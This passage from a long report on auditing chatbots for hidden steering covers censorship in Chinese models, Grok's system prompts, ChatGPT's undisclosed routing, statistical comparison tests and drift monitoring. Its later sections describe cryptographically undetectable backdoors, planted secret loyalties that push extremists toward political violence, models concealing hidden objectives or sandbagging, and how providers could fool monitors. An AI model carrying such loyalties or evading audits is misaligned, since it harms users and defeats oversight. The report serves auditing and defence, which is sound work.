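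If the app refuses a question that the downloaded model answers, a hidden instruction is only one possible cause. A filter usually returns the same fixed message, whereas a model following an instruction tends to vary its wording. The tester should also check that the two models are the same version and that the software running the downloaded copy doesn't add a system prompt. A copy hosted by another company is a less reliable comparison, because the host could have added controls. The 13% figure for V3 came from such a copy, on Microsoft's Azure service.

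Auditors can't test a distilled model in place of the censored original, because the censorship may not carry over. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, July 2026) describes a test by CTGT, an American AI company. CTGT trained a new model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt concerned China and the other did not. The DeepSeek model refused the political questions or gave answers that favored China, while the new model answered them and described the camps for Uyghurs that the original had denied. CTGT tested only one pair of models and has a commercial interest in distillation, but its result agrees with the low rates in DeepSeek's own distilled models. The Taiwan experiment had the opposite result, probably because the researchers deliberately included censored answers in the training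 examples.

### Chinese models compared with others

Pan and Xu, two political scientists, asked four Chinese models and five American ones 145 questions about Chinese politics to learn whether censorship is typical of Chinese models. The models dated from 2023 and 2025, and they asked most of them each question in 100 separate conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60%, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3%.

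Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. A false answer is weaker evidence of censorship than a refusal, because models also invent facts about people they know little about. Two of the Chinese models gave completely inaccurate answers about 8% of the time, within the 6% to 10% range of the American models. Only DeepSeek's rate, about 22%, was clearly higher.

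Chinese models might also refuse because they learn from the Chinese internet, where censors have already removed much of the relevant material. If so, models should refuse more often when asked in Chinese than in English. They did, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. Weaker technology or different customers might also explain the refusals, but these should affect all subjects alike, and the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive topics. Pan and Xu conclude that these factors may contribute but cannot explain the whole difference.

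Censored training data affects models from other countries. Fortune (2026) describes a paper in Nature that traced Chinese state media into CulturaX, a public dataset used to train language models, but stresses that the research doesn't show Beijing deliberately manipulating American companies' models. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) found signs of censorship bias in every model it tested, using a program that recognized sanitized text with 91% accuracy. If an auditor finds a pro-Beijing answer in an American chatbot, censored training data is therefore a likely explanation, and it requires no instruction or intent from the company.

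The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in September 2025 that, in its tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The absolute numbers were small, with DeepSeek V3.1 agreeing with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

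CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions, so these figures are not comparable with those for V3.1. The language of the question seems to affect Kimi's answers a great deal, and more than Pan and Xu's averages would suggest.

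CAISI is not neutral. It assesses "adversary" AI under a presidential plan, and the Commerce Secretary used its DeepSeek results to call reliance on foreign AI dangerous. This is a reason to check its findings against other sources, and the academic studies point in the same direction. CAISI's 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, lists capabilities, security and safeguards as its subjects, but not censorship.

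Averages by country also depend on which models a researcher picks, as the difference between BaiChuan and ChatGLM shows. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found the same problem across ten models in September 2026. Their more convincing experiments compare each model with itself, using a matched control in which the same political request is set in China, a foreign country or an invented place. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. General caution is unlikely to explain this difference, since only the setting changed.

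The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to mobilize people when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government, so the greater danger of organizing a protest in China probably doesn't explain the refusals alone. This pattern fits earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors often tolerate criticism but suppress anything that could bring people together. The models were less selective and also refused some criticism that involved no organizing.

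Refusals may be becoming a poor measure of censorship. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models that interpret images, seven of them Chinese. It used 200 photographs on sensitive subjects and collected 21,708 answers in Chinese and English, some to questions without a picture. Two other AI models judged separately whether each answer was a refusal and whether it advanced the Chinese government's account. A model that describes the man who stood in front of the tanks in 1989 as part of a military parade gives the user false information without refusing to answer.

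Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while answers that advanced the official account became more common. A deliberate change of policy is only one possible reason, because the newer models were also somewhat larger and the latest had a different design. Whatever the reason, an auditor who counted only refusals would have concluded that Qwen was becoming more open.

Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of an official-sounding answer, which would raise a 10% rate in English to 25% in Chinese. The effect appeared in every model, including the two that are not Chinese, so Chinese training data probably contributes to it. The Chinese models still gave such answers 1.6 to 3.2 times as often as the others, depending on which AI model judged the answers.

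Chinese models are sometimes more restricted in English than in Chinese, however. In June 2024 Willison shared an analysis of Qwen 2 that found over 80% fewer refusals in Chinese than in English, although some Chinese replies were lectures or nationalist propaganda. In Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba’s AI Bias Problem*, a Qwen model discussed Beijing's management of public opinion more openly in Chinese and Danish than in English. An audit in one language can therefore miss much of what a model suppresses.

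### The reported instructions in Qwen3

In February 2026, China Media Project (2026), the research group that also published the report by Colville and colleagues, described what looked like hidden instructions in Alibaba's Qwen3. When asked about China's international reputation, the model gave a wholly positive answer, although Pew Research Center surveys show that views of China are broadly negative, if improving. The group also obtained a list of rules from the model's reasoning, which included keeping the answer positive, focusing on China's achievements and avoiding criticism.

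The list is the model's continuation of an opening that the researchers wrote for its reasoning, not a recovered system prompt. The opening had the model remind itself of its "fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China" and ended with the number 1 and a colon. The researchers had assumed that there were rules to list. A model without any such rules would probably have produced a list as well.

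The contents also suggest that Qwen3 composed the list in response to the question. One rule was to answer in English, which fits a question asked in English but would be odd as a permanent instruction for a model used in many languages. When the researchers asked about China's human rights reputation, the list changed to include a rule against mentioning Western standards, whereas an instruction stored in a prompt would have stayed the same. The model gave the same list each time the researchers repeated a question, but as with the prompts that Zheng and colleagues extracted, repetition doesn't prove that the text exists outside the model's answers.

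The experiment is more informative about behavior. The researchers repeated it with the United States, Kenya and Belgium in place of China, and the model's lists for those countries called for neutral and objective answers. The forced opening can't explain this difference because only the country in it changed. Qwen3 therefore seems to have been trained to present China favorably. China Media Project reached the same conclusion, but described the method as still being tested. A simpler check would be to ask the model about the reputations of twenty countries without forcing any reasoning and compare its answers with opinion polls.

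### Who required the censorship

These audits firmly establish one of the four claims, the one about behavior. Several Chinese models withhold or slant information about Chinese politics, and the matched requests show that they do so because the subject is China.

For the downloadable version of R1, these studies also show that the censorship comes from the weights, not from a hidden instruction. The hosted services may have hidden instructions as well as filters, but none of the studies recovered any.

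The audits do not establish who ordered the censorship or why. Pan and Xu warn that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the censorship. They note that ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in their study that came out before the Interim Measures took effect, refused far less than the other three Chinese models. This fits the explanation that regulation was the cause, but ChatGLM also had academic origins, which could have made it more open.

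Official documents provide the best evidence about author and purpose. The law states its purpose, and the regulator has described how it enforces the law. After a campaign that began in April 2025, the regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. An investigator can use such documents to attribute the general policy to the Chinese state with some confidence, but not to identify the employees who chose the training examples or wrote the keyword lists. An investigator of a company in a country without such a law would not have these documents.

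A known policy does not explain every answer. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused. They suspect it did so because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. If they are right, a control meant for political content blocked a travel question, which probably nobody at DeepSeek or the regulator intended.

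## What answers alone cannot prove, and what a reference copy adds

Researchers could trace DeepSeek R1's censorship to its weights because anyone can download the model and run it with an empty prompt. Outsiders can't do this with ChatGPT, Claude or the current versions of Grok. They have only the answers, which may fit several explanations equally well no matter how many they collect.

### Two systems that give the same answers

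Camargo proves this for one kind of steering, in which the operator adjusts the probability of each word just before the software picks one. Take a fixed conversation. Let P(w) be the probability that the model assigns to the next word w, and let Q(w) be the probability that the operator would prefer. The proposition has one condition, which is that the operator never wants a word that the model could not produce:

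Q(w) > 0 ⇒ P(w) > 0

The operator can then turn P into Q exactly by giving each word the score

s(w) = (1/λ) × log(Q(w) / P(w))

Steering multiplies P(w) by e^(λ·s(w)). With this score, the multiplier is Q(w)/P(w), so the result is Q(w). But a developer could also train a model whose own probabilities are Q and offer it without steering. The two systems would give every possible answer with the same probability.

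Suppose a model favors a certain company in 50% of its answers and the operator wants 80%. If we treat each answer as a single choice, the operator can reach 80% at run time by multiplying the probability of a favorable answer by 1.6 and that of any other answer by 0.4. A second developer trains a model to favor the company 80% of the time and adds nothing at run time. A tester who asks either system 1,000 questions should get about 800 favorable answers. Asking a million questions would measure the 80% more precisely but would not help tell the systems apart. If the tester initially thought there was a 30% chance of run-time steering rather than training, the answers give no reason to change that estimate. Nor would they help determine whether the former employee's line about the chief executive or the model's training was the cause.

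The proposition's condition is mild because language models give almost every word some probability, though some software discards the least likely words before picking. It is less plausible that a real operator could choose the perfect score for every word in every conversation, because that would require knowing what the second model would do each time. An operator would more likely use a cruder method, such as a sentence in the system prompt. Crude methods have side effects, like Grok's remarks about South Africa under unrelated posts. Camargo extends the conclusion to hidden prompts, search and training, but the proof covers only adjusted probabilities. Answers can therefore still be evidence for one cause over another in a particular case, even though no general method can identify the cause from answers alone.

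Camargo also lists ways around the problem. Testers can measure response times or use log probabilities, which some services return to show how likely each word was. They can also compare the deployed system with a reference copy, or get privileged access to the operator's records. Background knowledge helps too, such as how abruptly Grok's repeated mentions of South Africa started and stopped.

Camargo's most thorough proposal is attestation. Secure hardware would sign a record of what was running at a given time, with digital fingerprints of the weights, the system prompt, the search setup and the steering rules. Changing any of these would change its fingerprint. If the operator also kept a tamper-evident log of changes, an investigator could check whether the prompt changed on the day the employee named. However, the prompt's fingerprint does not reveal its text, so an authorized auditor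 would still have to read the prompt. Camargo notes that attestation also can't establish that a policy is fair.

### Behavior that random questions miss

Everything so far assumes that the tester has seen the behavior. If it occurs in a fraction p of all prompts, the chance of not seeing it in n random prompts is (1 − p)^n. With 300 prompts, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.0099, so a tester who finds nothing can say with 95% confidence that the behavior occurs in less than about 1% of prompts. A chatbot that receives ten million prompts a day could still give almost 100,000 steered answers daily.

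If only one prompt in 10,000 meets the condition that activates a behavior, a tester who sends 300 random prompts has about a 3% chance of including one that does. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 prompts. Combining two ordinary conditions can easily produce one this rare. If one prompt in 100 concerns the company and, independently, one user in 100 writes from a government network, one prompt in 10,000 meets both.

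The calculation assumes that the tester recognizes the behavior when it appears. A refusal is easy to notice, but if steering raises the share of favorable answers from 50% to 60%, no single answer will look suspicious. But testers don't have to ask random questions. Anyone who suspected WhatsApp's rule about legal action could mention a lawyer in the first message. An insider who can name the activation condition may save testers thousands of prompts.

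### Backdoors that queries cannot detect

A skilled developer can make a condition too rare to find by searching. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it change the program's decisions. It could then sell applicants tiny changes to their applications, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantee approval.

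The researchers' method uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. The altered program checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the backdoor determines the output. Otherwise, the program decides as it would have before. If only one string of 256 bits is a valid signature for each application, a random guess has about one chance in 10^77 of being right.

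Without the secret key, the bank has no practical way to find even one application on which the original and altered programs disagree. A reference copy doesn't help, because this holds even if the bank can query both programs. Obtaining some of the doctored applications wouldn't help either, because the bank couldn't learn from them how to make new ones.

The proof assumes that the tester has a realistic amount of computing time and that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography also depends on such functions. The proof covers classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, rather than chatbots, but an operator could put a similar signature check in the software around a chatbot.

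Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the program's code. Their second method stays hidden even from someone who inspects the weights and training data, but they proved this only for two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer.

Someone who can only tamper with training examples has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training data. If the training procedure can learn the secret condition from those examples, a defender with the same number of examples can run the procedure again and learn it too. If the condition is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either. Kaneko found this pattern in experiments with four language models. But the result applies to defenders who have the model's weights and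 examples of inputs that do and don't activate the backdoor, and an outsider with black-box access has neither.

A backdoor that requires a secret key works only for people who have the key, so it is a poor tool for influencing the public. It would be more useful to a principal who wanted special treatment for a few users. Steering meant to affect many people has to activate in ordinary conversations, where testers can find it. But a loyalty can be hidden without cryptography, and auditors have missed planted loyalties that activated under much simpler conditions.

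### Comparing two sets of answers

When steering reaches ordinary users, a reference copy can show whether a bias in the answers comes from the model's weights or from something outside them, which the answers alone cannot show. Suppose the deployed system favors the company in 80% of its answers. If a reference copy with the same weights and no steering does so in 50%, something outside the weights causes the difference. If the reference copy also reaches 80%, the cause is probably in the weights.

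In practice, both percentages vary by chance. A two-sample test checks whether the difference between two sets of answers is larger than chance would normally produce. The number of answers needed from each version is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of favorable answers. The factor 7.85 reflects two conventional choices, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To tell 50% from 60%, the formula gives 385 answers per version, and a slightly more exact one gives 388, so a tester should plan for about 390. Telling 50% from 80% takes fewer than 40. Small differences are expensive to detect, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of answers. Telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560.

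These figures apply only to the question or fixed set of questions tested, so a result from asking one question 390 times may not hold for others. Testing more subjects also raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent subjects and a 5% risk for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

Other tests compare the whole text of the answers, so that nobody has to decide which ones are favorable. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets:

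distance = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If A and B come from the same system, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. The researchers then checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar each. Answers from 11 of them differed detectably from those of Meta's released weights. The differences don't imply political steering, because providers often compress models to save money, for example, and that changes the answers too.

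Gao and colleagues also found that training a Llama model on computer code changed how it continued passages from Wikipedia. A tester may therefore detect retraining without asking about the subject the developer had in mind. In the experiment with Qwen, censorship of Taiwan similarly affected other subjects.

*Don't Change My View* applies a similar test to political and religious steering through the system prompt. In one experiment, the researchers added a belief in a conspiracy theory to the prompt and told the model not to mention it. They then asked general political questions unrelated to the theory. The test detected the change in 61 of 62 cases with Claude Sonnet 4 and in all 62 with GPT-4o. It also raised one false alarm for each model among 38 unchanged prompts.

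The researchers also altered the long prompt xAI had published for Grok 4, giving it a conservative Christian outlook. The test correctly classified all 50 comparisons, 37 with the altered prompt and 13 without. This is encouraging, but all 37 used the same altered prompt, so it's unclear how well the test would detect a subtler change.

The test's sensitivity is also a weakness, because even a spelling mistake in the prompt can trigger a positive result. A positive result shows that something has changed, but not that the change is political or that anyone added an instruction. A tester needs a second measure, such as the share of favorable answers, to see which way the answers moved. The tester can also add the suspected line to the reference copy and check whether its answers then match those of the deployed system, much as researchers did with a line about South Africa.

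### The New York Times's test of Grok

In September 2025, The New York Times published a similar test. According to The Decoder, reporters used Grok's API to give it the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. They asked each version 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* notes that they asked the questions repeatedly, which reduces the effect of chance.

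One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to choose without "neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, which encouraged politically incorrect claims, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, xAI's updates had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

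The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The weights alone are therefore unlikely to have produced the rightward slant.

This is stronger evidence about cause than a collection of Grok's posts, because the reporters supplied the prompts themselves. If the same model answered each time, retraining can't explain why its answers changed with the prompt. The answers on abortion and discrimination suggest that the prompts influenced some subjects less than others.

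The reporters tested what the published prompts did, so they would have missed any effect of unpublished text, such as the old instructions that xAI blamed for the posts praising Hitler.

A tester could look for hidden instructions by putting the same questions on the same day to the live bot and to a recreation that uses the published prompt. If the live bot leaned further right than the recreation over several hundred answers, something unpublished would probably be responsible. The tester would still have to rule out harmless differences, such as the posts the live bot reads before it replies.

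The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant was a deliberate editorial choice for the audience on X. But the test shows only what the prompts did, and the evidence about the slant's purpose is still Musk's public complaints.

### Detecting silent changes

Testers without a reference copy can compare a system's answers with its earlier ones, but the results are harder to interpret because the weights may have changed along with everything else. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes between a provider changing how it delivers a model and replacing the model, both of which can happen under the same name. Providers reserve the right to do either and may announce it only in documents they can edit at any time.

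Such changes can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behavior reversed between the two tests, so anyone who had run only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model's behavior on the other date.

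Continuous monitoring can show when a change happened. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 services from ten providers and recorded the log probabilities of each reply's first token. These fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared the averages of adjacent 24-hour periods and looked for unusually large jumps. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes, including one in xAI's Grok 4. The method can detect a single step of additional training and costs about 14 cents a year per service.

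The monitoring cannot show what changed, because a new system prompt, a retrained model and new hardware can all cause a jump. When the researchers asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details. The date of a jump can still help an investigator. If the employee claims that someone changed the system in the second week of August, a jump that week slightly supports the claim, and a flat record counts against it if the change would have affected the monitored service.

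Most services do not return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model without them. The method uses inputs for which the two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable. At the lowest randomness setting, such an input produces sometimes one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the model can break the tie, so that only one of them appears. The researchers found such inputs for most of the services they tested, and the method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that use only answers.

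Many detected changes will have innocent causes. In 2025, for example, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them, even though they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak.

Political answers shift as well. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked how chatbots scored the same items in the weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections. For most models, scores for presidential actions given 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than scores given on consecutive days. For Mistral's chatbot, the difference rose from 0.67 points on consecutive days to about 1.0 at 25 days, mostly because of a single change to its system in the middle of the month. The news is unlikely to have caused Mistral's shift, since the other chatbots' results stayed steady.

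### ChatGPT's undisclosed routing

Monitoring an API doesn't reveal changes in an app. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked in 2025, but that September OpenAI began sending some ChatGPT conversations to a different model.

OpenAI had announced part of this in an early September blog post, which described routing for moments of "acute distress". *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by lex-au, reports that on 27 September someone posted on X that ChatGPT was passing a wider range of messages to an undocumented model called "gpt-5-chat-safety". The evidence was technical data from the app. This account comes from an individual, but The Decoder also reports that users had identified a model of that name.

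Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the routing the next day in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He wrote that OpenAI had started testing a system that could switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The system decided separately for each message and returned to the user's chosen model afterwards. Turley added that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users could not turn the routing off and that it was unclear to them when a switch had happened.

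Users may have noticed a change in tone, but a new model, a new system prompt or retraining could have caused it. The model's name in the app's data was much better evidence. A subscriber describes similar evidence in an undated complaint on OpenAI's forum, *There's been no official announcement, no consent*. They had selected GPT-4o, but most of the replies were labeled "GPT-5".

Turley's statement established the cause and made clear that OpenAI was responsible. The public has only his explanation of the purpose, that some conversations need extra care. The activation condition fits this explanation, but some subscribers accused the company of switching them to inferior models.

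Routing can also mislead researchers who use matched controls. Suppose a tester sends ChatGPT two versions of a request for advice about a dispute with a company, and mentions in only one that the user is very upset. If the router sends only that version to another model, the tester is comparing two models without knowing it. The answers could then differ even if neither model has an instruction about the company.

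### What spoils a comparison

Randomness can make a chatbot's answers differ even when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites earlier research in which answers from the same version of a model disagreed in 2.8% of cases for one model and 7.0% for another. Setting randomness to zero doesn't solve the problem, because different hardware and software round numbers differently.

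Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, asked the same Qwen model on three systems whether England had lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "yes" was 38% on the first system, 50% on the second and 56% on the third. With the randomness setting at zero, the model would answer "no" on the first system and "yes" on the third, although the weights and the question were identical. A reference copy on different equipment can therefore differ from the deployed system for purely technical reasons. Outsiders can't remove this source of error because they can't rebuild the systems that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use. They can estimate its size by comparing the reference copy's results on several systems, and should ignore any difference between the copy and the deployed chatbot that is no larger than this estimate.

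Personalization can have the same effect as steering. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) describes conversations in which users revealed their position on abortion and later asked about gun control. Grok was the only system in the study whose answers about guns matched the user's side on abortion. Two testers could therefore get opposite answers from Grok even if its instructions were the same for both. Using new accounts with identical histories avoids this problem but would miss steering that applies only to certain users.

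The same study uses answers collected from Grok 3 in February 2026 and from Grok 4.3 in July. The February answers can still be used for comparison, but nobody can ask Grok 3 new questions any longer. Anyone who expects a dispute over a chatbot's behavior should therefore save its full answers to a wide range of questions, with dates and settings, while that version is still available.

Companies often introduce a new version gradually, which weakens a comparison. *You've Changed* (2025) warns that a model may change while a tester is collecting answers, so that the sample contains both versions. Suppose 10% of requests go to a version that favors the company 80% of the time and the rest to one that does so 50% of the time. The combined rate is 53%, and distinguishing that from 50% takes about 4,350 answers from each system. If the company assigns versions by account, it is better to analyze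 each account separately, because 40 answers from one account may be enough to tell which version it has. Testers should also alternate between the deployed system and the reference copy when asking questions, so that a change during the test is easier to notice.

Finally, an operator may recognize the testers. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could identify their monitoring requests and give consistent answers only to those. This would not be difficult, since the requests consist of the letter "x" sent every hour. They think providers would be reluctant to try, because inconsistencies elsewhere could expose them and damage their reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This is plausible for a routine update but less so for a secret political instruction, which would be embarrassing in any case. Testers can ask ordinary questions from many unrelated accounts to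 make themselves harder to recognize, and can check whether other users get similar answers.

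## Experiments with deliberately planted loyalties

Nobody can say how well the usual methods find hidden instructions in real chatbots, because people can count only the instructions that somebody has found. xAI confirmed several instructions behind Grok's conduct in 2025, and WhatsApp confirmed the text in its help pages. If those were the only instructions of their kind, outsiders found all of them, but if there were fifty more, outsiders found very few.

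To measure how well a method detects hidden loyalties, researchers need cases in which they already know the answer. They plant a loyalty in a model, apply the method as an auditor would, and count how often it reveals the loyalty. They can also apply the method to an unmodified copy and count how often it falsely indicates a loyalty.

### A loyalty to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026), Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty to a politician, whom they call A, in three sizes of Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights), an open-weight model from Alibaba. The models encouraged users who held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help A, such as through sabotage or political violence. In other conversations, the models behaved like ordinary assistants.

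The researchers tested the models on new conversations written by an AI model that had not contributed to the training data. Each model encouraged extreme action in about 70% of the 200 conversations that met the condition. The rate was at most 2.5% when the conversation concerned A but the condition was absent, and at most 1% when an extreme user supported a different politician. Another AI model judged the answers and agreed with the researchers in 45 of the 50 cases they checked by hand. All five errors were false alarms, so the true rates are probably a little lower.

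On ordinary requests, the altered models were almost identical to the originals. For the 7-billion-weight model, the next-word probabilities differed by an average of 0.0043 nats per token, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. No reader would notice this, but a tester who could get both models' probabilities for the same text might, because the differences add up to about 4.3 nats over 1,000 tokens. That makes the text roughly 74 times (e^4.3) as probable under one model as under the other. The tester would then know that the models differed, but not that the difference involved a politician.

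### What the auditors knew

Lamerton and Roger wanted to know how much an auditor has to know in advance to find the loyalty, so they defined five levels of knowledge and wrote prompts that used only what an auditor at each level would know.

The five static tests used prompts fixed in advance. The simplest was to ask the model whom it secretly served. In the second, the tester wrote the opening words of the model's answer and let the model continue. The third did the same with a supposedly private note. The fourth dropped the chat format and had the model complete a sentence about the assistant's secret loyalty. In the fifth, the model wrote the user's messages as well as its own. Each test produced 30 answers per model and level.

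The researchers also used Petri, an open-source program in which one AI model plays a user and questions another over several turns. They ran 20 of these audits for each model at each level. The table gives the share of attempts in which one of the three main models accurately admitted the loyalty or displayed it.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Direct questioning | All five static tests together | Automated audits |
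|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also be secretly loyal to someone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | The above, and this loyalty's activation condition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | As at level 2, and the politician's name | 10–17% | 3–6% | Low |
| 5 | Both the condition and the name | 7–33% | 5–17% | 40–50% |

At the first three levels, none of the main models' 1,350 answers in the static tests contained an accurate admission. Each model gave 150 answers at each level, so its true rate of accurate admissions at any one of these levels is probably below about 2%.

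The result at level 3 is the most surprising, because the auditor knew what kind of user would activate the loyalty. The static tests asked about the condition without recreating it, which may explain why they failed. The automated auditor could play an extreme user, but it did not know which politician to support, and the models almost always refused when it chose the wrong one.

Naming the politician helped a great deal. If each direct question has a 10% chance of getting an accurate admission and the answers are independent, an auditor could easily ask the 29 questions needed for a 95% chance of at least one. At 17%, about 17 questions are enough.

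An auditor would find it harder to recognize the accurate answer. Under pressure, models often invent secret loyalties to satisfy the person asking. The AI model that screened the static tests flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, and the researchers rejected 35 after reading them. An answer counted only if it gave the right politician, condition and behavior, which Lamerton and Roger could check because they had planted the loyalty. An auditor at level 4 doesn't know the condition and so couldn't tell a correct admission from an invented one. The percentages therefore measure how often the correct answer appeared, and an auditor would recognize it less often.

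### Swapping in other politicians

With everything disclosed, the automated auditor played an angry supporter of A and asked for help with drastic action. The behavior appeared in 8 of 20 audits of the smallest model, 10 of 20 of the middle one and 8 of 20 of the largest. But the untrained version of the smallest model gave answers that looked loyal in 14 of 20 audits, so these numbers alone are not good evidence of loyalty. A small model with weak safeguards may go along with a persistent extremist, whichever politician the extremist supports. An auditor who compared only the trained and untrained versions of this model might have mistaken the loyal one for the neutral one.

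Lamerton and Roger used a matched control to separate loyalty from general compliance. They repeated the audit of the 7-billion-weight model with four other politicians in place of A. In the static tests at level 5, the model revealed or displayed the loyalty in 18% of answers about A and in 4% to 8% of answers about each of the others. A model that helped any extremist would have scored about equally for all five politicians.

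There were 50 answers per politician, so 18% is nine answers and 8% is four, and a difference that small between two politicians could easily be chance. The difference between A and all four others together is less likely to be chance, and the automated audits found a difference in the same direction on three of their four scores. But matched controls work only if the tester can make the behavior appear, and at level 4 the model showed its loyalty to A so rarely that swapping the names in the automated audits made no clear difference.

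The choice of controls also matters. Lamerton and Roger trained another model less selectively, and it encouraged extreme action for politicians other than A in 19 of 100 conversations. Most of these involved politicians who resembled A. The rate was 9 of 17 for one of them and 0 of 11 for a more distant figure. An auditor who compared A only with a close ally might have seen little difference and missed the loyalty. Using several controls, including rivals, makes this mistake less likely.

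An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular politician could in principle run the test on every combination of politician and activation condition. With 20 politicians, 50 conditions and 20 audits of each combination, that would take 20,000 audits, and the right condition would still have to be on the list. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive even for a moderately long list.

The loyalty persisted when the loyal examples were mixed into a much larger amount of ordinary training data. Three models trained this way showed it in 56% to 65% of qualifying conversations, but in only 3 of 300 automated audits, and those 3 audits were all at level 5. Inspecting the training data worked better. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 random training conversations for each of these models, and between a third and 71% of the ones it rated most concerning were loyal examples. However, outsiders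 rarely have the training data, and this check would find nothing if the loyalty came from a line in the system prompt.

### Audits with more access

Lamerton and Roger knew what they were looking for when they wrote their tests. In an earlier blind audit, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues asked auditors to find a model's hidden objective without telling them what it was. They had trained the model to pursue high scores from the program that graded its answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had only black-box access.

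Only one team was in that position, so bad luck or lack of skill could explain the failure. But the result agrees with others. Lamerton and Roger note that direct questioning succeeded 0% of the time in the Marks study under realistic conditions, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite a later audit in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator and gave it 56 models to audit. Each was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, using one of four combinations of training methods. Models with the behavior called "secret loyalty" subtly favored Russia's interests when discussing policy. Models with another behavior gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers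 but treated everyone else normally.

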